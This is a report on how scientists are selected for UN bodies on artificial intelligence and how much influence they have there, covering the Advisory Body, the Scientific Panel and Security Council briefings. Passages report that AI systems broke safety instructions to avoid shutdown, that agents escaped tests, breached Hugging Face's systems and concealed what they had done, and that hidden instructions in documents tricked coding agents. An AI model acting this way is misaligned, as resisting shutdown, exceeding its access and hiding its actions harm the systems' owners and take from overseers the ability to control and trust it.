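# Scientists on UN bodies for artificial intelligence: selection, outputs and influence

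## The three roles and how scientists are chosen for them

Since 2023 the main organs of the United Nations have brought outside researchers into their work on artificial intelligence (AI) in three roles. In July 2023 the Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI and invited two outside experts to speak. That October the Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), whose 39 members spent a year developing recommendations for governing AI internationally. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) in August 2025. Its 40 members, who began three-year terms in February 2026, assess the scientific evidence about AI for governments.

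The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, can create UN bodies, appoint people to them and set the budget, but it can only recommend policies to governments. The Security Council has fifteen members and can make decisions on peace and security that every state must follow, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and can convene advisers and propose candidates, but cannot bind any government.

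Therefore, no expert in any of these roles can make decisions that bind governments, but the roles let experts present their views to people who have that power.

### Briefers to the Security Council

A briefer is an outside person who speaks to the Council at the start of a meeting, without a vote and without any role once the meeting ends. Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure allows it to invite people "whom it considers competent for the purpose" to supply information. There is no application process, fixed term or list of criteria. In practice, the country that holds the presidency, which rotates monthly, shapes the list of briefers, and its representative proposes the invitations to the Council when the meeting opens. Other members seldom object. *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer* describes an exception from October 2020, when Russia held the presidency and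 the Council voted on an invitation to a meeting on chemical weapons in Syria.

The United Kingdom made the July 2023 meeting on AI one of the signature events of its Security Council presidency, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. British diplomats prepared the concept note, which included questions for discussion, and the foreign secretary was to chair. Besides the Secretary-General, the preview named two speakers: Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The UK was also preparing to host the first major summit on AI safety, and the Council meeting was part of the same campaign.

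The pairing of a speaker from an American company with one from a Chinese academy looks deliberate. If this case is typical, it helps a scientist a good deal when a country that wants AI on the agenda has its month in the chair and its diplomats already know the scientist's work. Three months later, Zeng had a second UN role as a member of the Advisory Body.

### The Advisory Body

The Secretary-General alone chose the members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Under its terms of reference, reprinted in an annex to its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), he was to draw on nominations from member states and a public call. The body was to have 38 members from government, business, civil society and academia, plus a member secretary, with a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. The term was one year, which the Secretary-General could extend. Members served in a personal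 capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. They had to give him two advisory reports, the second of which could include detailed recommendations for a new international AI agency.

Candidates had about three weeks to apply, and the criteria were loose. The UN e-mailed its call on 9 August 2023, and Moreira (2023) forwarded it to an internet-rights coalition the next day in *UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body*. Nominations, including self-nominations, closed on 31 August. The UN asked for leading expertise in AI governance or in a field that uses AI, and said it would evaluate nominees on their "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute", according to its page *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. It received more than 2,000 nominations, and the Secretary-General picked 39 people from 33 countries, according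 to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

Scientists did not dominate the advisory body. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists the Emirati minister for AI, a member of the Saudi parliament, the chief technology officers of OpenAI and Sony, and a Franciscan friar who lectures at the Pontifical Gregorian University. None of the body's four leaders held a scientific post at the time. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish secretary of state, and James Manyika, a senior vice president of Google's parent company. The co-rapporteurs were Ian Bremmer, who heads a political-risk consultancy, and Marietje Schaake, a policy director at Stanford University.

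### The Panel

Governments wrote the rules for the Panel. In September 2024, UN member states committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments and others. They made this commitment in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The UN General Assembly set the terms for both bodies on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*.

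The resolution requires the Panel to produce one report a year that synthesises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and to present it at the Global Dialogue. The Panel may also produce thematic briefs (short reports on single issues), set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can assess evidence relevant to a decision but have no mandate to recommend one. Military uses of AI are outside the Panel's remit.

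Selection for the Panel had more stages than selection for the Advisory Body. The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. Candidates filled in a form and sent a CV of at most three pages, both in English. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* invited people from AI research, applied fields such as health, climate and agriculture, and ethics, law, economics and governance. Some people heard of the call through official channels, such as the University of Jijel in Algeria, which circulated it to its academics.

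Three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology; UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture; and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). Guterres announced his list of 40 on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly appointed all of them that month in a recorded vote requested by the United States. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

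The resolution's criteria were outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The Secretary-General also had to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states, a phrase that left unresolved a disagreement about how much say governments should have. A government's backing could therefore help an applicant but was not required. The criteria do not show how the reviewers weighed expertise against balance. The Inquirer reported that the United States complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel.

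At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

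Panel members serve three-year terms, longer than any the Advisory Body offered. Their positions are still not fully secure, because the Assembly may revisit the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, and the resolution contains no rule on reappointment.

### The odds, and who gets in

On average, a nominee to the Advisory Body had a chance of just under 2%, and an applicant to the Panel about 1.5%. These averages are not much use to a particular researcher, because the selectors wanted a balance of regions, genders and disciplines, so candidates competed mostly with people who resembled them on paper. For example, two Americans and one Latvian got onto the Panel. If, hypothetically, 300 Americans and ten Latvians had applied, their chances would have been 0.7% and 10%.

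Candidates from small countries were not guaranteed a seat either. The 40 members have 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Applicants came from more than 140 countries, so more than 100 countries had candidates but no member.

Nationality also matters more than place of work. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists eight people with posts at universities in the United States, but only two of them count as American. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia both teach at Princeton, which puts that university at its limit of two, and ETH Zurich also has two members. The Advisory Body worked similarly. Manyika counted for Zimbabwe, Mira Murati of OpenAI for Albania, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft for New Zealand. This evidence suggests that a researcher who has emigrated from a country with few AI specialists to a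 leading laboratory has an unusually good chance of being chosen.

The two membership lists differ most in where people work. The counts below use each person's main post, which was a matter of judgement for some people with several.

| Main post | Advisory Body | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| University or academic institute | 15 | 27 |
| Company | 6 | 7 |
| Government, regulator, parliament or court | 9 | 0 |
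| Other (public research agencies, nonprofits, media, UN) | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 39 | 40 |

Academics have replaced the officials, which fits the change of task from policy advice to scientific assessment. Some Panel members are still close to their governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. The share of members from companies has hardly changed, and Microsoft and Google have had staff on both bodies.

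About a dozen members of the Advisory Body had technical research or engineering posts, while roughly 30 of the Panel's 40 members are computer scientists or engineers. The others include two physicists, a physician, a philosopher (Mark Coeckelbergh), a former chief economist of a sovereign wealth fund (Leslie Teo) and a scholar of children's rights online (Sonia Livingstone). The Panel has 19 women and 21 men.

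Although the Panel's co-chairs have won prizes, its members include four assistant professors, two associate professors and a senior lecturer, so researchers can be chosen before they become full professors. But all four assistant professors work at Princeton, Carnegie Mellon or ETH Zurich, so their selection is weak evidence that the Panel is open to junior researchers in general.

No member of the Advisory Body became a member of the Panel. Former members may not have applied, or the selectors may have wanted new people. The only person with a formal position in both is an official, Amandeep Singh Gill, who sat on the Advisory Body as the Secretary-General's technology envoy and now coordinates the Panel's secretariat as head of ODET.

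### Pay and time

Panel members receive no salary. The open call describes membership as a "non-remunerated position", in line with the Advisory Body's recommendation that experts serve as volunteers. The Advisory Body's terms of reference mention no fee for its own members, and rule 39 provides none for briefers. The European Union, by contrast, pays the experts on its scientific panel for AI and covers their travel and subsistence, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel*.

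The workload is heavy for a volunteer post. Candidates for the Panel had to commit to meeting, drafting and reviewing. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) counted more than 60 virtual meetings and a three-day plenary within three months of its first session. Not every member attended every meeting, but Bengio told the General Assembly in June that most had two or three a week, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automated transcript. At that rate, a member would have attended some 25 to 40 meetings in those three months, in addition to reading and writing. There were seven working groups, and members ranked the ones they wanted to join. Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule, and other volunteers handled urgent editorial decisions.

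The Advisory Body worked at a similar pace, delivering its interim report in under two months, consulting for five, and writing its final report in under three. A professor whose university counts such service as part of the job can take on this unpaid work, and so can a research director whose company sees some benefit in it. For a freelance researcher or someone at a small nonprofit, the lack of pay is presumably a barrier, and rules on regional balance do not remove it.

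### Less visible ways in

Members have help producing these reports. The Panel's preliminary report names three people from the UN University, the UN's research and teaching arm, who helped with editing and drafting: Jiaee Cheong, Kevin Kohler and Max Springer. To protect the Panel's independence, they answer to the Panel on the substance of the text and to their university only on administrative matters.

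The report also names nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments, including three from UNESCO and two each from ITU and the UN human rights office. ODET supplies the coordinator and eight more people for coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. According to the UN, the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work, and the Panel's findings need no UN approval. These staff posts are ordinary jobs, so they are a more realistic aim than membership for someone who wants to make a living in this field. However, staff could not also serve on the Panel, because UN employees are barred from membership.

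Experts can also contribute without joining a UN body. In 2024 the Advisory Body listed 47 consultation events, from the World Economic Forum in Davos to the Russian Internet Governance Forum, and 19 "deep dives", which were expert sessions on subjects such as children, standards, and peace and security. In May 2024 the envoy's office also surveyed experts on AI risk for the Advisory Body, and 348 people from 68 countries responded. The office invited people whom it and the members already knew, including participants in the deep dives, and then others whom early respondents suggested, so someone outside those circles had little chance of hearing about the survey. The Panel has consulted outside experts less so far, but Bengio said in June 2026 that it might set up a way to consult experts and stakeholders beyond its members.

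Almost anyone can make a written submission. Before the Advisory Body first met, the UN invited papers of about 2,000 words on global AI governance, with a deadline of 30 September 2023, and promised to use them, with attribution, as background for the members. In late 2024 it sent out a questionnaire on the design of the future Panel. The AI Policy Lab (2025), a research group led by the former Advisory Body member Virginia Dignum, was among the respondents. Others wrote without an invitation. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), published while governments were still negotiating the Panel's form, set out a design that drew on the experience of earlier institutions.

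## The case that these bodies give scientists influence

In September 2024 the Advisory Body proposed a UN scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting where governments could discuss its findings. By July 2026 governments had created both, and the Panel had published its first report. People who believe that these roles give scientists real influence usually start with this example.

They also argue that the Panel helps governments that have few AI experts. "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand", Secretary-General António Guterres said in the press release that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued with its report. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in the same release that the report is the first to describe the uneven benefits of AI in a shared scientific language. Both men helped build these bodies, so their praise is weak evidence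 on its own.

Countries that can't evaluate advanced AI systems themselves have reason to rely on the Panel's assessment, because they have no better one of their own. Morocco's delegate told the General Assembly in June 2026 that governments had until then learned about AI from the companies building it, according to UN Transcripts. Uganda's delegate said that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI argued that a global panel would narrow the gap in knowledge between AI companies and everyone else, and that pooling the work would be more efficient than having each country do its own. It also examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them, while seven rich countries had joined all seven.

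### From proposal to institution

The Advisory Body wanted the panel and the meeting to work together. It modelled them on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate.

In the same month, at the Summit of the Future in New York, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact and committed to creating both bodies. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations on the details, which ended with resolution 79/325 in August 2025. IISD (2025), a sustainable development think tank, reported that the Global Dialogue had a ceremonial launch that September. The Panel published its report on 1 July 2026, and the first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July, with Estonia and El Salvador as co-chairs.

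The panel and the dialogue were two of seven recommendations. The others have had more mixed results.

| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body proposed | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | An annual report, quarterly digests on AI for development, and ad hoc reports on new risks | Adopted with changes: an annual report, plus thematic briefs when the Panel sees a need |
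| 2. Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year, alongside existing UN meetings | Adopted with changes: one meeting a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| 3. Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI, and a forum to find gaps | Unclear |
| 4. Capacity development network | Linked centres offering training, computing power and data | Taken up: Brazil named a global network of AI capacity-building centres among the UN initiatives it supports |
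| 5. Global fund | Money and donated resources for countries that lack computing power, data or skills | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
| 6. Data framework | Common principles and standards for AI training data, and model agreements for sharing data | Unclear |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | A small office to support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | Partly met: ODET, which covers digital technology in general, coordinates the Panel's secretariat |

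In July 2026 the Panel found that jurisdictions still lacked comparable standards for evaluating AI. A standards exchange was therefore still needed, though work on one may have continued.

Governments moved fastest on two of the cheaper items, a panel of unpaid experts and an annual meeting. The fund needs much more money. In 2025 Guterres published a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity, but Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a favourable Chinese commentary, still listed how to finance and run the fund among the questions that need study. The record shows that advisers can persuade governments to create more channels for advice, but it is much weaker evidence that they can persuade governments to pay for something.

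The Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to recommend an international AI agency. It discussed the idea but left it out of its seven recommendations, citing the practical difficulty of building large international institutions, and said its judgment might change if the risks became more acute. Some of its success probably comes from asking for things that governments could accept.

### How much credit the advisers deserve

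Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel "the direct product" of an Advisory Body recommendation. That is correct as an account of the formal sequence, but the idea is older. In 2018, Canada and France announced plans for an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. That project became the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller group of countries that the Advisory Body later named as a possible partner for the new panel. The Advisory Body itself cited the IPCC and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation as precedents for its proposal.

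The dates also complicate the claim, because the final report and the Compact appeared in the same month. An agreement among 193 governments takes more than a few weeks to negotiate, so the negotiators had presumably settled most of the text before then. If the advisers shaped the Compact, they did so mainly through their interim report of late 2023 and their regular briefings of member states during 2024.

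The Advisory Body's members can fairly claim credit for the Panel's design. Drawing a loose analogy with the IPCC, they specified independent experts serving unpaid and in a personal capacity, an annual report, support from UN agencies, and a link to a meeting of governments. Nearly all of this survived the negotiations, but diplomats secured the agreement to create the Panel. Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, told the General Assembly that one diplomat had negotiated the Panel into existence for a bloc of 134 developing countries, and that its independence had been contentious in those talks. Without the Advisory Body, the UN might well still have created a panel, perhaps later or with more government control.

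### The Preliminary Report

The *Preliminary Report* is the main product so far of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Ressa said the members wrote it in roughly a month and a half. They met in person only once, in Madrid in April.

The members also agreed in Madrid that each of them could read the whole text at the end of the drafting and decline to support it. The report would record any dissent, but no member could block publication. Nobody dissented, although members endorse the report only broadly and need not agree with every point.

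This procedure made the report cautious. According to UN Transcripts, Ressa told journalists that readers were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The Panel's supporters see this caution as an advantage, because a government that distrusts American companies or Chinese officials may accept a modest claim on which American, Chinese and Russian experts agree.

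The Panel divided its work into seven domains.

| Domain | Main finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | AI is improving faster than the methods for evaluating and governing it | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI built for specific tasks brings real gains where local services can make use of it | In India, AI helped to screen over 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, within a care network that could treat them |
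| Economy | Gains depend on investment in skills, data and reorganisation, and it is uncertain who will receive them | Employment of young Americans in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security and environment | AI is developing faster than efforts to reduce its risks | Attackers who hid instructions in documents tricked AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
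| Human rights, information and democracy | The design of AI systems causes more harm than individual outputs | Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves few of the world's languages well, and children face greater risks | Machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" |
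| Management and governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects | Human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement |

The concentration of AI development and the control of AI systems are themes in several domains. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, and companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Those companies also design most of the safety tests for their own models, so governments mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and it cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

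The less dramatic findings may be the most useful to a government without AI experts. For example, the Panel describes a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students using an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on maths practice problems than students without AI, and those using a tutoring system that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, however, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, and the tutoring system reduced this harm. An education ministry could use that result when deciding what software to buy, without having to evaluate any AI model itself.

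#### The evidence dilemma

The Panel's central argument is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may choose the wrong policy based on weak evidence, but by the time the evidence is strong, the harm may already have happened. Bengio, Ressa's co-chair, says that a typical study on employment, for example, takes one or two years, and that AI keeps improving in the meantime.

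The idea comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate assessment that Bengio also chaired. He borrows from risk management. Scientists can tell governments which scenarios are plausible and how serious each possible outcome would be, and governments can then prepare for several of them. This lets scientists give useful advice before the evidence is conclusive, but the advice depends heavily on their judgement of what is plausible.

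The Panel lists several areas where it could not reach confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across the economy
- how AI will affect employment overall
- how much AI increases the risk that terrorists or other private actors will cause a pandemic
- how much energy, water and other resources AI uses over its full life cycle
- the full effects of the global AI supply chain
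- which governance instruments work in practice
- how people's individual dealings with AI add up to effects on society

The gap on governance matters most for the Panel's influence, because even if governments let the Panel recommend policies, it could seldom show that a particular rule works.

Members are barred from making recommendations, but they still choose what to emphasise, and two statements in their report are very close to recommendations. They describe a move from moderating content to regulating the design of systems as the "most urgent governance shift required", and they call a UN platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists a "promising option". Bengio defends the ban. He told journalists that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and he cited political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as a warning.

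### The first thematic brief

The Panel can also respond to events between annual reports. On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, it released an unedited advance version of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The paper is about an incident that summer in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, breached the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation by OpenAI.

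According to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities. The Panel was more worried about training. It concluded that current methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal that its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In this case, all three had occurred together in a real system.

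The Panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It did not predict a severe case, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to expect that AI will remain controllable. It warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that more capable agents could be stopped. That is a reasonable reading of a single incident, which shows that the three conditions can occur together but gives little evidence of how often they will.

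The brief is good evidence that the Panel can work quickly. In June, Ressa had listed topics for future briefs, such as child safety and the environment. Loss of control was not among them, so the members apparently changed their plans within weeks. The brief is close to the ad hoc reports on new risks that the Advisory Body proposed.

In its brief, the Panel reviewed practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. UN News journalists read the brief as a call for action, as the title of Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) shows. Although the Panel had no mandate to recommend policies, its members put pressure on governments and companies to act.

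### Signs that governments are using the work

The clearest sign of demand came at the co-chairs' briefing to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. About 35 delegations spoke, including the European Union and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, and none opposed the Panel. The United States did not speak. Romania's delegate said that the Panel was more ready than the member states to look at AI from different angles, and France's delegate urged it not to be afraid to sound the alarm.

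Many delegations wanted recommendations as well as evidence. The Group of 77 asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China also asked for practical recommendations. But India wanted the Panel to stay out of policy prescription and to give opportunities as much attention as risks. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. The lack of recommendations weakens the argument about governments without AI expertise. A ministry with few specialists may struggle to turn an assessment into a policy, and several of the countries that most need help were asking for that step.

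Governments had also arranged for the Panel's work to feed into the Global Dialogue. This gives Panel members regular access to many governments, which few scientists have. El Salvador's delegate said that the Dialogue's co-chairs were looking for ways to bring Panel members into its thematic discussions, and the UN expected more than 30 of the 40 members in Geneva. The Panel promised to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and to accept new tasks from member states.

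However, scientists can have access without influencing decisions. The June statements came before the report was published, so they show what governments hoped for, not what they did with the findings. The United Arab Emirates offered to explore "follow-up action", which is much less than changing a law or budget. It is also early to expect such changes, since national laws often take years and the Panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027. Governments are to discuss that report at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

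## The case that scientists are heard but governments decide

Sceptics say the UN gives scientists a platform but no power. The Security Council is the main test of this view because its decisions can bind every state. If a scientist's advice could lead directly to international rules on AI, it would do so there.

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). It discussed AI again in September 2025 and September 2026, both times while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

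| Meeting | Presidency | Outside briefers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun (Meta and New York University), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University) |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Yejin Choi (Stanford University) |
| September 2026 | France | Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) |

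### The first meeting, July 2023

According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Zeng said that current AI systems process information without understanding it, so people cannot trust them as responsible decision-makers. He therefore argued that AI should not make life-and-death choices or conduct negotiations between countries. He said that people must keep effective control of every AI-enabled weapon, for example by not overloading the operator, and that humans should always take the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

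He also said that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. He said nobody had found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses or given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people, and that the second problem might take decades to solve. He wanted the UN to play a central role in governing AI. He suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, because he expected experts to agree more easily on scientific points and then help members decide.

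Clark spoke mostly about companies, including his own. He said that only they had the computers, data and money to build the most powerful systems, and that governments could not leave the technology to them alone. He warned that people could misuse AI, for example by using a system that is good at biology to make weapons, and that systems could be unpredictable because their developers do not understand how they work. He said there were no standards for testing the safety of advanced AI, which gave companies an advantage in dealing with governments. He mainly asked governments to invest in testing, since they cannot hold a company to account for a flaw they cannot measure.

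China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN and said that people must be able to press a pause button at critical moments. But he wanted countries to be free to set up governance systems suited to their own conditions, and he attacked developed countries for forming exclusive technology clubs. The American delegate welcomed further discussion in the Council but did not endorse a central role for the UN. He promoted his own government's initiatives, including voluntary guidelines for companies and a political declaration on military AI.

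Several members doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI. Brazil preferred the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, and warned against treating a mostly civilian technology as a security problem. Ghana also wanted the wider membership involved. Russia's delegate called the connection between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and rejected any supranational oversight body. Ecuador, by contrast, called for a legally binding framework.

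The meeting lasted just over two hours and ended without a decision. None of the fifteen members responded to Zeng's proposal for a working group. Switzerland's delegate did quote his statement that AI should never pretend to be human, and a briefer can expect little more influence than that during the meeting itself.

Zeng did better than his proposal. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published his remarks the next day under the title *AI for the good of international peace and security* (Zeng, 2023). In October he joined the Advisory Body, and in 2026 the Panel cited his index of how countries govern AI. It is hard to tell how much the briefing helped him, because he was invited to give it for the reputation he already had.

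### Scientists who disagreed

LeCun told the Council in December 2024 that there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. He expected AI to match and surpass human intellect, probably within a decade or two, but thought that guardrails would keep it under human control. He wanted governments to help build free, open-source models and ensure that regulation did not hinder them. His scientific advice suited his employer, Meta, which was then giving away its own models. According to a United Nations transcript, he told the Council that people had downloaded them 650 million times.

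Li asked for public investment. She said the cost of data and computing power had concentrated innovation in a few large corporations and countries. She proposed a multilateral research institute in which governments would pool resources and set norms for responsible development.

Nine months later Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award with LeCun, gave a very different assessment of the risks. He said some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that always follow instructions. He warned of concentration of power, malicious use and loss of human control. He asked for far more safety research, closer government oversight, and technology to verify that countries keep their agreements.

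At the same meeting, Choi was more concerned with who gets to build AI. According to the UN transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), she urged governments to fund models that learn from much less data, share computing power with universities and poorer countries, and train researchers across borders. She also pointed out that leading models perform worse in many languages other than English.

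The Council therefore heard two eminent scientists disagree about whether AI might threaten humanity, and it has no procedure for settling such disagreements. A delegate who dislikes one expert's conclusion can cite the other. The Panel has an advantage here because its members had to write a text they could all broadly support.

Between the two meetings, American policy changed far more than the science did. In December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who chaired the first meeting, called for "rules of the road" and praised the vision behind the Global Digital Compact. By September 2025 Donald Trump had succeeded Joe Biden, and the American delegate told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress, according to the United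 Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. This reversal is some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because an election changed the position of the most important government in AI and nothing the scientists said prevented it.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France called the fourth meeting after AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into outside systems over the summer. Security Council Report described it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

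Bengio asked for much more than he had a year earlier. In the text he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy. Governments would license frontier AI (the most advanced systems) as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy, and would require developers to carry liability insurance. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. He rejected the companies' claim that a race prevents them from slowing down.

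The heads of those companies also asked governments to act. Altman said nobody should build advanced systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe, and called for international standards and fast incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluating and verifying what models can do. Delangue described how OpenAI's agents had breached his company, Hugging Face. The company defended itself with a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reported.

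Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global governance, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Trump had said earlier that week that his government would reject efforts to control the technology. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

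China called for shared global governance at the meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That falls far short of accepting Bengio's plan. A government that wants the freedom to set its own rules may not let outside experts decide which Chinese systems are safe to train. American opposition also lets China support global governance without saying which controls it would accept.

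Press accounts of the meeting describe speeches and mention no resolution. Governments made some progress outside the Council that week. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University, mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The deal overlaps with Bengio's request for shared incident reporting, but his speech cannot have caused it, because the American treasury secretary had already said that the two countries were discussing a notification mechanism. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make AI central to the G20, a group of major economies, when Britain takes over the presidency in 2027.

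### Company heads beside scientists

People from companies have briefed the Council since its first meeting on AI, when Clark spoke alongside Zeng, but the balance between them and academics has changed. In September 2025 both outside briefers were academics, and a year later three company heads and one academic spoke.

The companies' presence can help the scientists, because a professor's warning is harder for a government to dismiss as alarmism when the people selling the technology agree with it. Miliband told the Council that the tech leaders were saying disaster prevention "cannot be left to them", and added that they were right. Bengio had said much the same, but Miliband based his argument on the companies' admission.

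However, company heads also have an interest in which rules governments choose. Altman and Bengio both wanted evidence of safety before anyone built a dangerous system. Altman asked companies not to go ahead without it, while Bengio wanted independent experts to judge the evidence and governments to grant or refuse a licence. A diplomat who heard only that everyone was worried would miss this difference. The case for inviting scientists is strongest here, because someone with no product to sell must be able to say that the companies' proposals are not enough.

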